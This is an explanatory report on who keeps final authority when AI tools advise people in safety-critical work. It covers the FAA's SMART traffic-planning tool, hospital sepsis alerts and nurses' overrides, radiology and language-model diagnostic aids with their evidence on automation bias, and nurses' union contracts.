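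The lawmakers also asked which AI models SMART uses and how it performs in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage. A separate group of House Democrats raised the possibility that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information". That worry applies more to a language model, which can invent facts, than to a conventional forecasting model, which is more likely to get the timing of a storm or the size of a queue wrong. Testers would need to look for different faults in each, so Duffy's phrase "dumb AI" does little to answer the question of which models SMART uses.

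How much testing the FAA was legally required to do is also in question. The lawmakers cited a White House budget office memorandum that classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before deployment, obtain an independently reviewed impact assessment and train operators. The FAA could argue that a planning layer falls outside this category, and the lawmakers asked for its written determination if it had taken that view.

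The airlines' trade group was more enthusiastic. Its chief executive, Chris Sununu, said in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the FAA's June announcement of the contract, that SMART was "an encouraging step forward" and that airlines were coordinating closely with the FAA. But three days before the launch, Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026) relayed a Politico report that airlines still could not find out whether they could opt out. Both accounts may be accurate, since airlines could support the project without being ready for its launch.

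The FAA tried to reassure its critics. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported on 2 October that Representative Don Beyer said a conversation with Bedford had eased some of his worries. A week later, Beyer signed the letter asking for a pause. Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* reports the FAA's public answer that its staff review every recommendation, local leaders can decline, and testing and training are continuing. That answer addresses who decides, but it also confirms that the FAA was still testing a tool already in operational use.

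The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. Counted from the launch, it would have ended on 20 December. The FAA expanded SMART on day 50, and Ryan notes that the announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The FAA may have had good internal evidence for moving early, but it had published none beyond the savings.

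### The ground stop and the second letter

Three days after the expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to halt departures across the country from about 3:54 to 8:15 p.m. The timing led reporters to ask about SMART. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin first said, "We're looking at that" (Tangermann, 2026, *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*). Later that day, he said investigators had found no evidence of AI-related interference.

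*FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reported that officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in ageing equipment. Duffy said SMART had no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main systems that controllers use to track aircraft. Officials were still investigating why the equipment had become overloaded, and the FAA and the vendor both had an interest in clearing the tool. Still, there is no evidence of a link between SMART and the ground stop, and the lack of a direct connection to the tracking systems makes a link less likely.

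Twenty-four House Democrats wrote to the FAA again on 24 November, calling the expansion sudden and SMART "largely untested". *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would keep air traffic control running if the tool failed. The second question matters even if SMART played no part in the ground stop, because traffic managers who come to rely on it will need another way to plan when it is down. The lawmakers also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of deployment.

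They asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would respond to them directly. In October, House Democrats had also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. Ryan's article on the second letter mentions that request but no decision on it.

### Can a controller override a plan that a manager has accepted?

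In their October letter, the lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic management specialists can override a SMART recommendation after local leaders have accepted it. They also asked how much weight staff should give the recommendations. The FAA has said publicly that local leaders may decline a recommendation, but that does not answer either question.

Controllers are responsible for separation, so if two of the twelve flights in the storm gap get too close, the controller must turn one away, whoever approved the route. It is harder to say who should decide earlier, when no two aircraft are in conflict but she thinks twelve flights are too many. Planning is a different job from separation, but a bad plan makes separation harder. If she has to accept all twelve flights, she may spend the next hour with little room for a mistake or an unexpected request from a pilot.

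She may also know things the manager and the software do not. SMART has staffing data, but a count of people on shift might not show that one is exhausted or that another is a trainee handling this kind of weather for the first time. Pilots may have just told her that the gap is rougher than it looks on the weather display. If she cannot refuse the plan on these grounds, she is bound by SMART's recommendation once her manager, who was free to reject it, accepts it.

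The difference in harm between the two possible errors is a reason to let the controller object. If sending too many aircraft into the gap would do ten times as much harm as needlessly sending them the long way round, she should refuse whenever her chance of being right exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. This follows from the rule p > C / (C + B), where p is her chance of being right, C = 1 is the harm of a needless detour, and B = 10 is the harm of sending too many aircraft into the gap.

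But a late refusal can do more than add ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel to each flight. Once other centres have planned around the gap, sending the twelve flights elsewhere may overload a neighbouring controller. This is a reason to give controllers a say before the manager accepts a plan, when it is still easy to change, and a quick way to object afterwards. It is a weaker reason to forbid late overrides, since a ban could leave a controller with more traffic than she can safely handle.

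The lawmakers also asked whether the FAA records accepted and overridden recommendations in its National Traffic Management Log or something similar. Such a record would let the agency check whether controllers tend to override bad plans or merely unfamiliar ones. But if controllers expect to be punished for overriding the tool, they will do it less often, and the log will make the tool look better than it is.

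## Hospital nurses and sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment is critical, so many American hospitals run software that scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Hospitals describe these alerts as advice, but an alert often starts a protocol, and a nurse who disagrees may need a doctor's permission to stop it. Her position resembles that of an air traffic controller whose manager has accepted a SMART plan, because the system is close to binding for her even though it is advisory for the organisation.

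### From a patient's record to an order

Most sepsis alerts use vital signs and laboratory results, according to *Transforming clinical data into wisdom* (2020), an article for nurse leaders. Developers use machine learning on past patients' records to work out which combinations of readings tend to come before sepsis. One common type of model, logistic regression, multiplies each reading by a weight, adds up the results to get a number z, and converts z into a probability:

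risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a patient's readings give a z of −3, a risk of about 5%. Then her heart rate climbs and adds 1 to z, which raises the risk to about 12%. If the hospital has set its threshold at 6%, the software now issues an alert. A lower threshold would catch more cases of sepsis but also interrupt nurses more often about patients who do not have it.

When a sepsis alert appears on the screen, the hospital's protocol determines what staff do next, such as drawing blood or starting intravenous fluids. The model estimates the patient's risk, but managers and vendors, who are not at the bedside, have already decided how much risk justifies an alert and what treatment should follow.

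### A blood test in Sacramento

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, got an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure it was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia, which, like infection, can change white blood cell counts. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal story, reports that she understood hospital rules to require the sepsis protocol after an alert. She would have needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she said she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and increase his costs. The test came back negative.

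UC Davis described its rules differently, telling the Journal that it recommends the protocol after an alert but does not require it. It said a nurse who feels strongly that the protocol makes no sense for a patient should use her judgment and contact the doctor. It also said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless the override is "blatantly against standards of care".

The two accounts differ less than they seem to. In both, the nurse calls a doctor and could be punished for some overrides. A nurse deciding whether to ignore an alert has to guess how a manager would judge her if the patient turned out to have sepsis. A written policy that left the decision to Beebe gave her little real authority if she believed she could be disciplined for an honest mistake.

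Even so, drawing the blood may have been the right decision. Suppose that missing a case of sepsis does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary blood test. Under the rule p > C / (C + B), with C = 50 and B = 1, Beebe should skip the test only if she is more than 98% sure the alert is wrong. Leukaemia patients are unusually vulnerable to infection, which makes it hard to be that sure. The negative result does not show that the test was a mistake, because Beebe had to decide before she had the result.

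### Fluids for a dialysis patient

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an order that could do serious harm, given to Adam Hart, a nurse for 14 years at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Hart was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told him to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

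Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were not working well enough, and he warned that fluid given quickly could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A doctor overheard the argument and instead prescribed dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said it sees AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams.

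This is Hart's account, and nobody can know what the fluids would have done. The woman may well have had sepsis. But Hart objected to the treatment that the protocol called for in response to the alert, so a more accurate model would not have settled the argument.

The threshold for refusing is also much lower for fluids than for Beebe's blood test. If giving fluids to a patient who cannot clear them does about as much harm as withholding them from one who needs them, a nurse should refuse whenever she is more likely to be right than wrong. A hospital could therefore make the same alert binding for a blood test and advisory for fluids. It would also need a quick way to bring in a doctor, who may know of a third option. Hart's patient got a third option because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

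### Do the models outperform nurses?

The best-known evaluation of a sepsis model found results poor enough to cast doubt on the model's authority, though it did not compare the model with nurses directly. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of a model by Epic, whose electronic records many American hospitals use, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model issued alerts for 33% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and in 18% of all stays.

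| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight was correct, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Many of the correct alerts added little, because staff were already treating the patient. Wong and colleagues found that the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about 5 in every 1,000 hospital stays.

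These numbers affect whether a hospital should require a blood test after every alert. If a missed case is 50 times as harmful as an unnecessary test, and each of those 5 patients benefits, the tests prevent 5 × 50 = 250 units of harm and cause 159. If a missed case is 30 times as harmful, they prevent 150 and cause 159, so the requirement does slightly more harm than good. Including the nurses' time, which this calculation leaves out, would weaken the case for the requirement.

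One of nurses' main complaints is the time alerts take. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He said policy requires staff to check each one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests its monitoring tools and that care teams make the decisions. Mitchell's figure is an estimate, and a system with half its alerts correct would be far more accurate than Wong and colleagues found Epic's model to be. But even a fairly accurate system can do harm if it sends nurses away from sicker patients.

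Epic says that its model improved outcomes in studies in clinical settings and that a second version performs better. Both claims could be true, because a model can help some patients despite frequent false alarms, and the Michigan results come from a version that is now several years old. But according to Scientific American, later evaluations found the original substantially less accurate than advertised. A hospital should therefore measure the new version's sensitivity and alert rate on its own patients before basing orders on its alerts.

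The results for another system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), are more encouraging. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) monitored about 590,000 patients at five hospitals and focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

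The study was not randomised, so it cannot show that fast confirmation caused the difference. Clinicians may confirm alerts sooner on well-staffed wards, where patients get better care in other ways too, and that would exaggerate the benefit. They may also confirm sooner when a patient is obviously very ill, which would hide some of it. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records. A confirmed alert is one where the clinician and the system agreed, so the study provides little evidence about which should prevail when they disagree.

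Researchers have more often compared the software with simpler scoring systems than with nurses. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* (2025) reports that machine-learning models identify deteriorating patients more accurately than rule-based methods such as the National Early Warning Score, which assigns points for abnormal vital signs. But it cites a review of 14 models in use at hospitals, and accuracy figures from after the model was introduced had been published for only one of them.

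UC Davis tried the BioButton, a chest sensor, alongside existing care in its bone marrow transplant unit. The device tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing, and alerted nurses to changes. Beebe, who is also a union representative, told Scientific American that the alerts were vague and that nurses noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster. Managers had told nurses the device could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, but she pointed out that earlier signs include slurred speech and trouble waking, which it did not measure. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

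### What nurses know that the record lacks

Ziad Obermeyer, a health policy professor at Berkeley, told Scientific American that models lack important information that staff pick up, such as how patients walk and answer questions. Nurses often make the same point. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) tested it in *The fifth vital sign* by asking nurses on four Mayo Clinic units to rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale. The ratings covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient over one shift). Only 169 serious events occurred, but the nurses' worry predicted deterioration within 24 hours.

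CONCERN, a system developed at Columbia University, estimates patients' risk from signs that nurses are worried. Its developers noticed that when something seems wrong, nurses check on patients more often and write comments such as "seems off". Initial results suggested that CONCERN could warn of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Researchers then ran a randomised trial in 74 clinical units, and UCSF CODEX's *Q&A with Kelly Gleason, PhD, RN, FAAN, on the CONCERN study* describes reductions in deaths and sepsis.

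The CONCERN trial was randomised, so it is better evidence of a benefit to patients than the TREWS study. But it does not show that software outperforms nurses, because CONCERN depends on nurses noticing that something is wrong. If hospitals taught nurses to wait for alerts before taking a closer look, the system would lose the information that makes it useful.

### How a prediction changes a nurse's judgment

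Researchers who study AI in safety-critical work have developed a method called Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with an AI system when its output is good, mediocre or bad. They describe an experiment with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked under four conditions:

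- no AI assistance
- a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data in the patient's vital signs
- both the prediction and the annotations

The researchers scored how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

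A decline of more than 100% is possible because participants can rate emergencies lower than other cases. Suppose that without AI they rate emergencies 3 points higher on average. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline removes it, and a 120% decline turns it into −0.6, which means they worry slightly more about the patients who are not in danger.

An average can hide this. If every prediction were either very good or very misleading, with the midpoint effects of a 60% gain and a 108% loss, the tool would raise the average score as long as fewer than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. A hospital that looked only at the average might approve the tool even if nurses using it misjudged one patient in four.

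Participants handled some cases easily on their own but got them wrong after seeing a misleading prediction. This is automation bias, which the researchers do not attribute to laziness. In follow-up analyses, participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, so a right to override it would not have helped them much.

Annotations highlighting the relevant data did not protect people in the experiment from a bad prediction either. Adding them to the prediction made no significant difference, and on their own they had a similar but weaker effect. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who worked on TREWS, told Scientific American that people will not use a tool they cannot understand, and that an alert should identify the signals behind it. An explanation might still have helped Beebe make her case to a doctor.

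The experiment is limited because nearly all the participants were students, and they read old cases instead of looking at patients. Hart noticed a catheter, evidence that a set of readings might leave out. The largest effects also come from the best and worst predictions, not typical ones. Still, the result fits an account from Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Michigan. He told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

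### How many nurses can override the software

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 on a survey of 1,042 registered nurses by National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States. In the survey, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% said they could not override it at all. That 31% was only about 78 nurses, or 7% of everyone surveyed.

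The union surveyed 2,300 of its members for a report published in 2024. According to Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, 60% did not trust their employers to put patient safety first when introducing AI, 48% said automated reports often failed to match their own assessments, and 29% said they could not override the AI with their own judgment.

These figures come from a union that *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of hospital AI. Nurses who had bad experiences may have been more likely to answer. The surveys also record what nurses believe about their hospital's rules, and the UC Davis dispute shows that managers may describe the same rules differently. But a nurse who believes she cannot override an alert will probably follow it, so these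 beliefs matter even when they are mistaken.

Some systems are hard to override because nobody on duty can change them. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) is an AI Now Institute report that draws on focus groups with nurses. It opens with a fictional nurse whose day combines real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the software that scheduled her for a shift she asked not to work. Because she is a composite, her story cannot show how common this problem is. Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without telling them who is responsible when a tool makes an error.

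### What nurses have bargained for

National Nurses United wants nurses to have the right to override AI when this is "clinically appropriate" and within their scope of practice, without the threat of discipline or dismissal. The union has helped organise more than 20 demonstrations over AI, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. This right would help a nurse in Beebe's position, but someone would still have to decide afterwards whether an override had been clinically appropriate. UC Davis's exception for blatant violations requires a similar judgment, although it gives nurses more room for honest mistakes.

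Some unions have instead sought a say before a hospital introduces a tool. National Nurses United says the 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, bars the hospital from using AI without union approval. Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions negotiated a broader agreement in 2025, which MIT Sloan's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) calls the first comprehensive effort of its kind by a major healthcare employer. Early involvement would let nurses object to an automatic order for fluids, for example, before it reached a patient. They would still need a way to object at the bedside, because an early review can't anticipate every patient's needs.

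AI became a more common subject of contract talks in 2026. Peltz (2026) reported in February that the union for more than 4,000 striking nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian had reached a tentative deal with the nurses' first AI safeguards there. In June, nurses at Munson Medical Center in Michigan approved a contract with "guardrails on AI and technology" (Milligan, 2026).

A right to override clinical alerts does not address nurses' worries about being replaced or monitored by AI. The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* describes 12 nurses who reviewed cases for a hospital. Management told them to keep using an AI tool after they had cleared the backlog from a strike, then laid them off in July. The nurses believe the software replaced them. At Kaiser, nurses object to AI that monitors their work. One advice nurse wondered whether her managers would discipline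 her for "going off script", according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026). Kaiser says its performance evaluations improve patient outcomes.

The most recent of these contracts covers about 1,500 nurses and nurse practitioners at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh. They ratified it on 26 October 2026, eleven days after 99% of those voting authorised a strike, and it runs until October 2029. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that the contract includes the hospital's first agreement on AI, "to protect staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgment". His article gives no specific terms on overriding an alert or on discipline. The hospital's owner said it was pleased with the contract and mentioned pay and benefits, but not AI.

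A contract that promises to protect clinical judgment might let a nurse override an alert on her own authority, protect her from punishment only if she calls a doctor first, or merely repeat what UC Davis and St. Rose Dominican already say about their own systems. To protect a nurse like Beebe, the contract would have to state whether she needs approval before she overrides an alert and what happens if she is wrong. The order Hart received came from a charge nurse following a protocol, so a clause that covered only instructions from software might not have protected him.

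## Doctors and diagnostic AI

A nurse who disputes a sepsis alert usually has to call a doctor, who can overrule the alert. Doctors also have diagnostic software, and the evidence that it outperforms them is much stronger than the evidence that sepsis alerts outperform nurses. Even so, doctors have kept nearly all their formal authority.

Radiology was expected to be the first specialty in which doctors lost the final decision to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that "we should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would outperform them within five years. By 2020, companies offered 119 AI products for radiology, but most assisted radiologists rather than reading images alone. The tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves for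 clinical decisions typically have the same supporting role.

### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested how much radiologists gain from this kind of support. They had 227 radiologists diagnose chest X-rays of past Stanford patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), or with both. Each radiologist worked under all four conditions, so the researchers could compare the same person's performance across them.

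The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gave a probability for each condition but had no access to the clinical history. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged every answer against the averaged opinion of five chest specialists at another hospital. Accuracy therefore means agreement with this panel. If the AI detected something the panel had missed, that would count as an error.

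By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would rate the first as more likely to have it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of its prediction and a radiologist's own reading would raise that to 88%.

When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but on average their estimates came no closer to the panel's verdict. Seeing the clinical history did bring them 4% closer to the panel, so radiologists normally have useful information that the AI lacks.

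Gains in some cases cancel out losses in others, so the average obscures both. The predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero. They did harm when the AI's probability was intermediate, or when the radiologist, working without the AI, had been confident that nothing was there. Distrust does not seem to be the main explanation, because only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate.

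### How radiologists waste a good prediction

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight and treat it as independent of their own reading, even though both are based on the same X-ray.

Bayes' rule shows what they should do instead. It works with odds, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. The radiologist should multiply her own odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the AI's output is among patients with the condition than among patients without it:

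new odds = own odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 10% chance of a lung infection, and the AI's output is 16 times as common in infected patients as in uninfected ones. This likelihood ratio of 16 should raise her odds from 1/9 to 16/9, a probability of 64%. But Agarwal and colleagues estimate that radiologists act as if they had raised the likelihood ratio to the power of 0.26. Rounding the power to 1/4 turns the 16 into a 2, so her odds rise only to 2/9, a probability of 18%.

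This can change what happens to the patient. Judging by their recommendations, the radiologists considered a missed condition about twice as bad as a false alarm. By the same reasoning as the override rule, with C = 1 for a needless follow-up and B = 2 for a missed infection, she should recommend a follow-up whenever the probability of infection exceeds 1/3. The AI's prediction should have persuaded her to recommend one, but at 18% she does not.

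Treating the AI's prediction as independent can be worse, because it can move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection. The radiologist sees a shadow on some of the X-rays, and the AI gives some of them a middling score.

| Patients | Infection | No infection | Share infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Middling AI score | 30 | 90 | 25% |
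| Radiologist sees a shadow | 80 | 120 | 40% |
| Shadow and middling score | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Taken alone, a middling AI score points towards infection, because it occurs in 30% of infected patients and 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 3. A radiologist who has seen a shadow and treats the score as separate evidence multiplies her odds of 2/3 by 3 and gets a 67% probability of infection. But the shadow also affects the AI's score, which is usually high when an infection causes the shadow. A middling score therefore suggests that the shadow is harmless, and the correct probability is 20%. Her mistake makes her more certain that the patient needs a follow-up when she should drop it.

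Giving the AI too little weight reduces this error. With a power of 1/4, her estimate would still rise from 40% to 47% when it should have fallen. According to Agarwal and colleagues, underweighting alone would never leave a radiologist worse off than having no AI, because her estimate would at least move in the right direction. Ignoring the overlap can leave her worse off, which explains why the AI's uncertain predictions did harm.

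One remedy is to stop showing radiologists the prediction in every case. For one condition, the researchers calculated the best way to divide cases among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost all cases. If it costs far more, radiologists should handle about half, mostly without seeing the prediction. Nobody in the experiment worked under this arrangement, which might change how radiologists behave. For example, a radiologist who knows that the AI has passed a case to her may infer that it is difficult.

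Radiologists may also change how they use a tool over time. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, while a hospital system introduced an AI tool. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, although some still rejected about half.

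During the study, the number of scans each radiologist read in a month nearly doubled. The radiologists may have deferred to the tool more often because they had learned that it was usually right, or because they had less time to check it. If they had less time, overload would have shifted real authority to the tool. Patients' death rates did not change, which is somewhat reassuring, but whether the radiologists were right to defer more often cannot be judged from agreement rates alone.

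### Using AI to decide how many radiologists look

In traditional breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, according to Lund University. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to standard double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises two earlier papers from the trial, which reported 44% less screen-reading work and 29% more cancers detected. Double reading takes 2,000 readings for every 1,000 women, so a 44% cut leaves 1,120. If the whole saving came from dropping second readings, about 880 of every 1,000 mammograms were read by only one radiologist.

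Less reading could have meant more missed cancers. The trial's final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., 2026), therefore counted interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026).

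ecancer describes this as a 12% reduction, but that is about 82 cancers against 93, and chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The trial's firm result is that the AI-supported arrangement was not meaningfully worse on this measure. Nor did it cause more false alarms. According to epocrates, both arrangements correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

AI-supported screening also caught a larger share of the cancers. Standard reading found 73.8% of them. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, that implies about 5.0 per 1,000 found at screening. A 29% increase brings that to 6.4, or about 80% of the total. AI-supported screening found roughly 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Standard screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers at the next round, and some might never have caused harm. It will take longer to learn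 how many women benefited from the extra diagnoses.

MASAI probably succeeded where the X-ray experiment did not because much of its benefit did not depend on radiologists weighing a prediction correctly. The trial used the AI's risk score to assign second readers to the mammograms most likely to show cancer. This allocation would have been better even if radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight. The trial cannot prove this explanation, because radiologists also received the AI's marks, and the software and task differed from those in the X-ray experiment.

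The AI in MASAI controlled whether a second radiologist read a mammogram, but a radiologist still read every one. This is a much smaller transfer of authority than Hinton predicted. The AI saved the radiologists time, and AJMC quotes Gommers as saying they could use it for other clinical tasks and perhaps shorten patients' waiting times.

### Language models on written cases

Language models can attempt more of a doctor's job than image-reading software can. Given a written description of a patient, they can suggest diagnoses, further tests and treatments.

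In an early trial, GPT-4 scored higher on its own than doctors who could use it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how, in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Some could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of this research, gives the median scores as 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

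The trial did not test why the doctors gained so little. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. The type of task may matter too. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points in a different trial, where 92 doctors decided how they would manage patients in five written cases. Using GPT-4 also added about two minutes per case.

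Doctors' scores came closer to the AI's when researchers organised how the two worked together. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI each assessed the case separately. The AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians who worked with it was small enough to be due to chance.

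Making an AI system's advice more persuasive can lead doctors to accept more of its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice that contradicted their view 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted incorrect advice 35% of the time, down from 92%.

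If the citations caused both changes, they help with 43 more of every 100 correct suggestions and do harm with 57 more of every 100 incorrect ones. They therefore improve the overall result only if the model is right in more than 57% of the cases where it and the doctor disagree and one of them is right. A strong model may well exceed that threshold, but the doctor would still have lost much of her ability to catch its mistakes. This effect is called automation bias, and a genuine reference can make it worse.

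Some comparisons use real patients' cases instead of invented ones. The newsletter Dose of AI reported in April 2026 that an OpenAI reasoning model had outperformed experienced emergency doctors at diagnosis, including on cases from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Real cases are better evidence than teaching cases, but someone had already questioned and examined these patients and written down what seemed important.

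### Language models in the clinic

The largest tests in working clinics come from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its patients see clinical officers, who treat patients independently, much as nurse practitioners do. A tool called AI Consult uses an OpenAI model to check the officers' notes during the visit and flag possible mistakes.

Michigan Public (2026) describes how one officer, Njeri, was examining a baby when she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope, which the software could not have detected. She said that on any other day she would have sent the child home. She credits the software with prompting her to refer him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

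An early study suggested that AI tools often catch clinicians' errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered 39,849 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented one treatment error in about every 14 visits. Reviewers identified errors from visit records, so the errors did not necessarily harm anyone.

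A randomised trial then measured outcomes for more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The tool was safe and improved clinicians' notes and decisions, but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. ReachMD reports that treatment failed in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% without it.

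The two results are compatible. The earlier study implies about seven fewer treatment errors per 100 visits, but treatment failed in only about two of every 100 visits in the trial. Most errors that reviewers notice must therefore have no serious short-term effect, perhaps because many primary care patients recover anyway. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. With about 4,800 patients in each group, a 2% failure rate is about 96 people, and preventing ten of those failures would be hard to distinguish from chance.

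Better scores on written cases are therefore weak evidence of better health. The Kenyan studies also compared clinicians with and without AI, and neither let the AI treat patients alone, so they cannot show whether clinicians using AI still do worse than AI alone in actual care, as they did on written cases. More evidence is coming from a trial with the American healthcare provider Included Health, described in Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*.

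### Utah's experiment with AI prescriptions

Doctors have begun to give up formal authority over routine prescriptions, but not over the diagnoses on which AI has most clearly outperformed them. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections. The system may not prescribe controlled substances, change a treatment plan or start a new prescription, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*.

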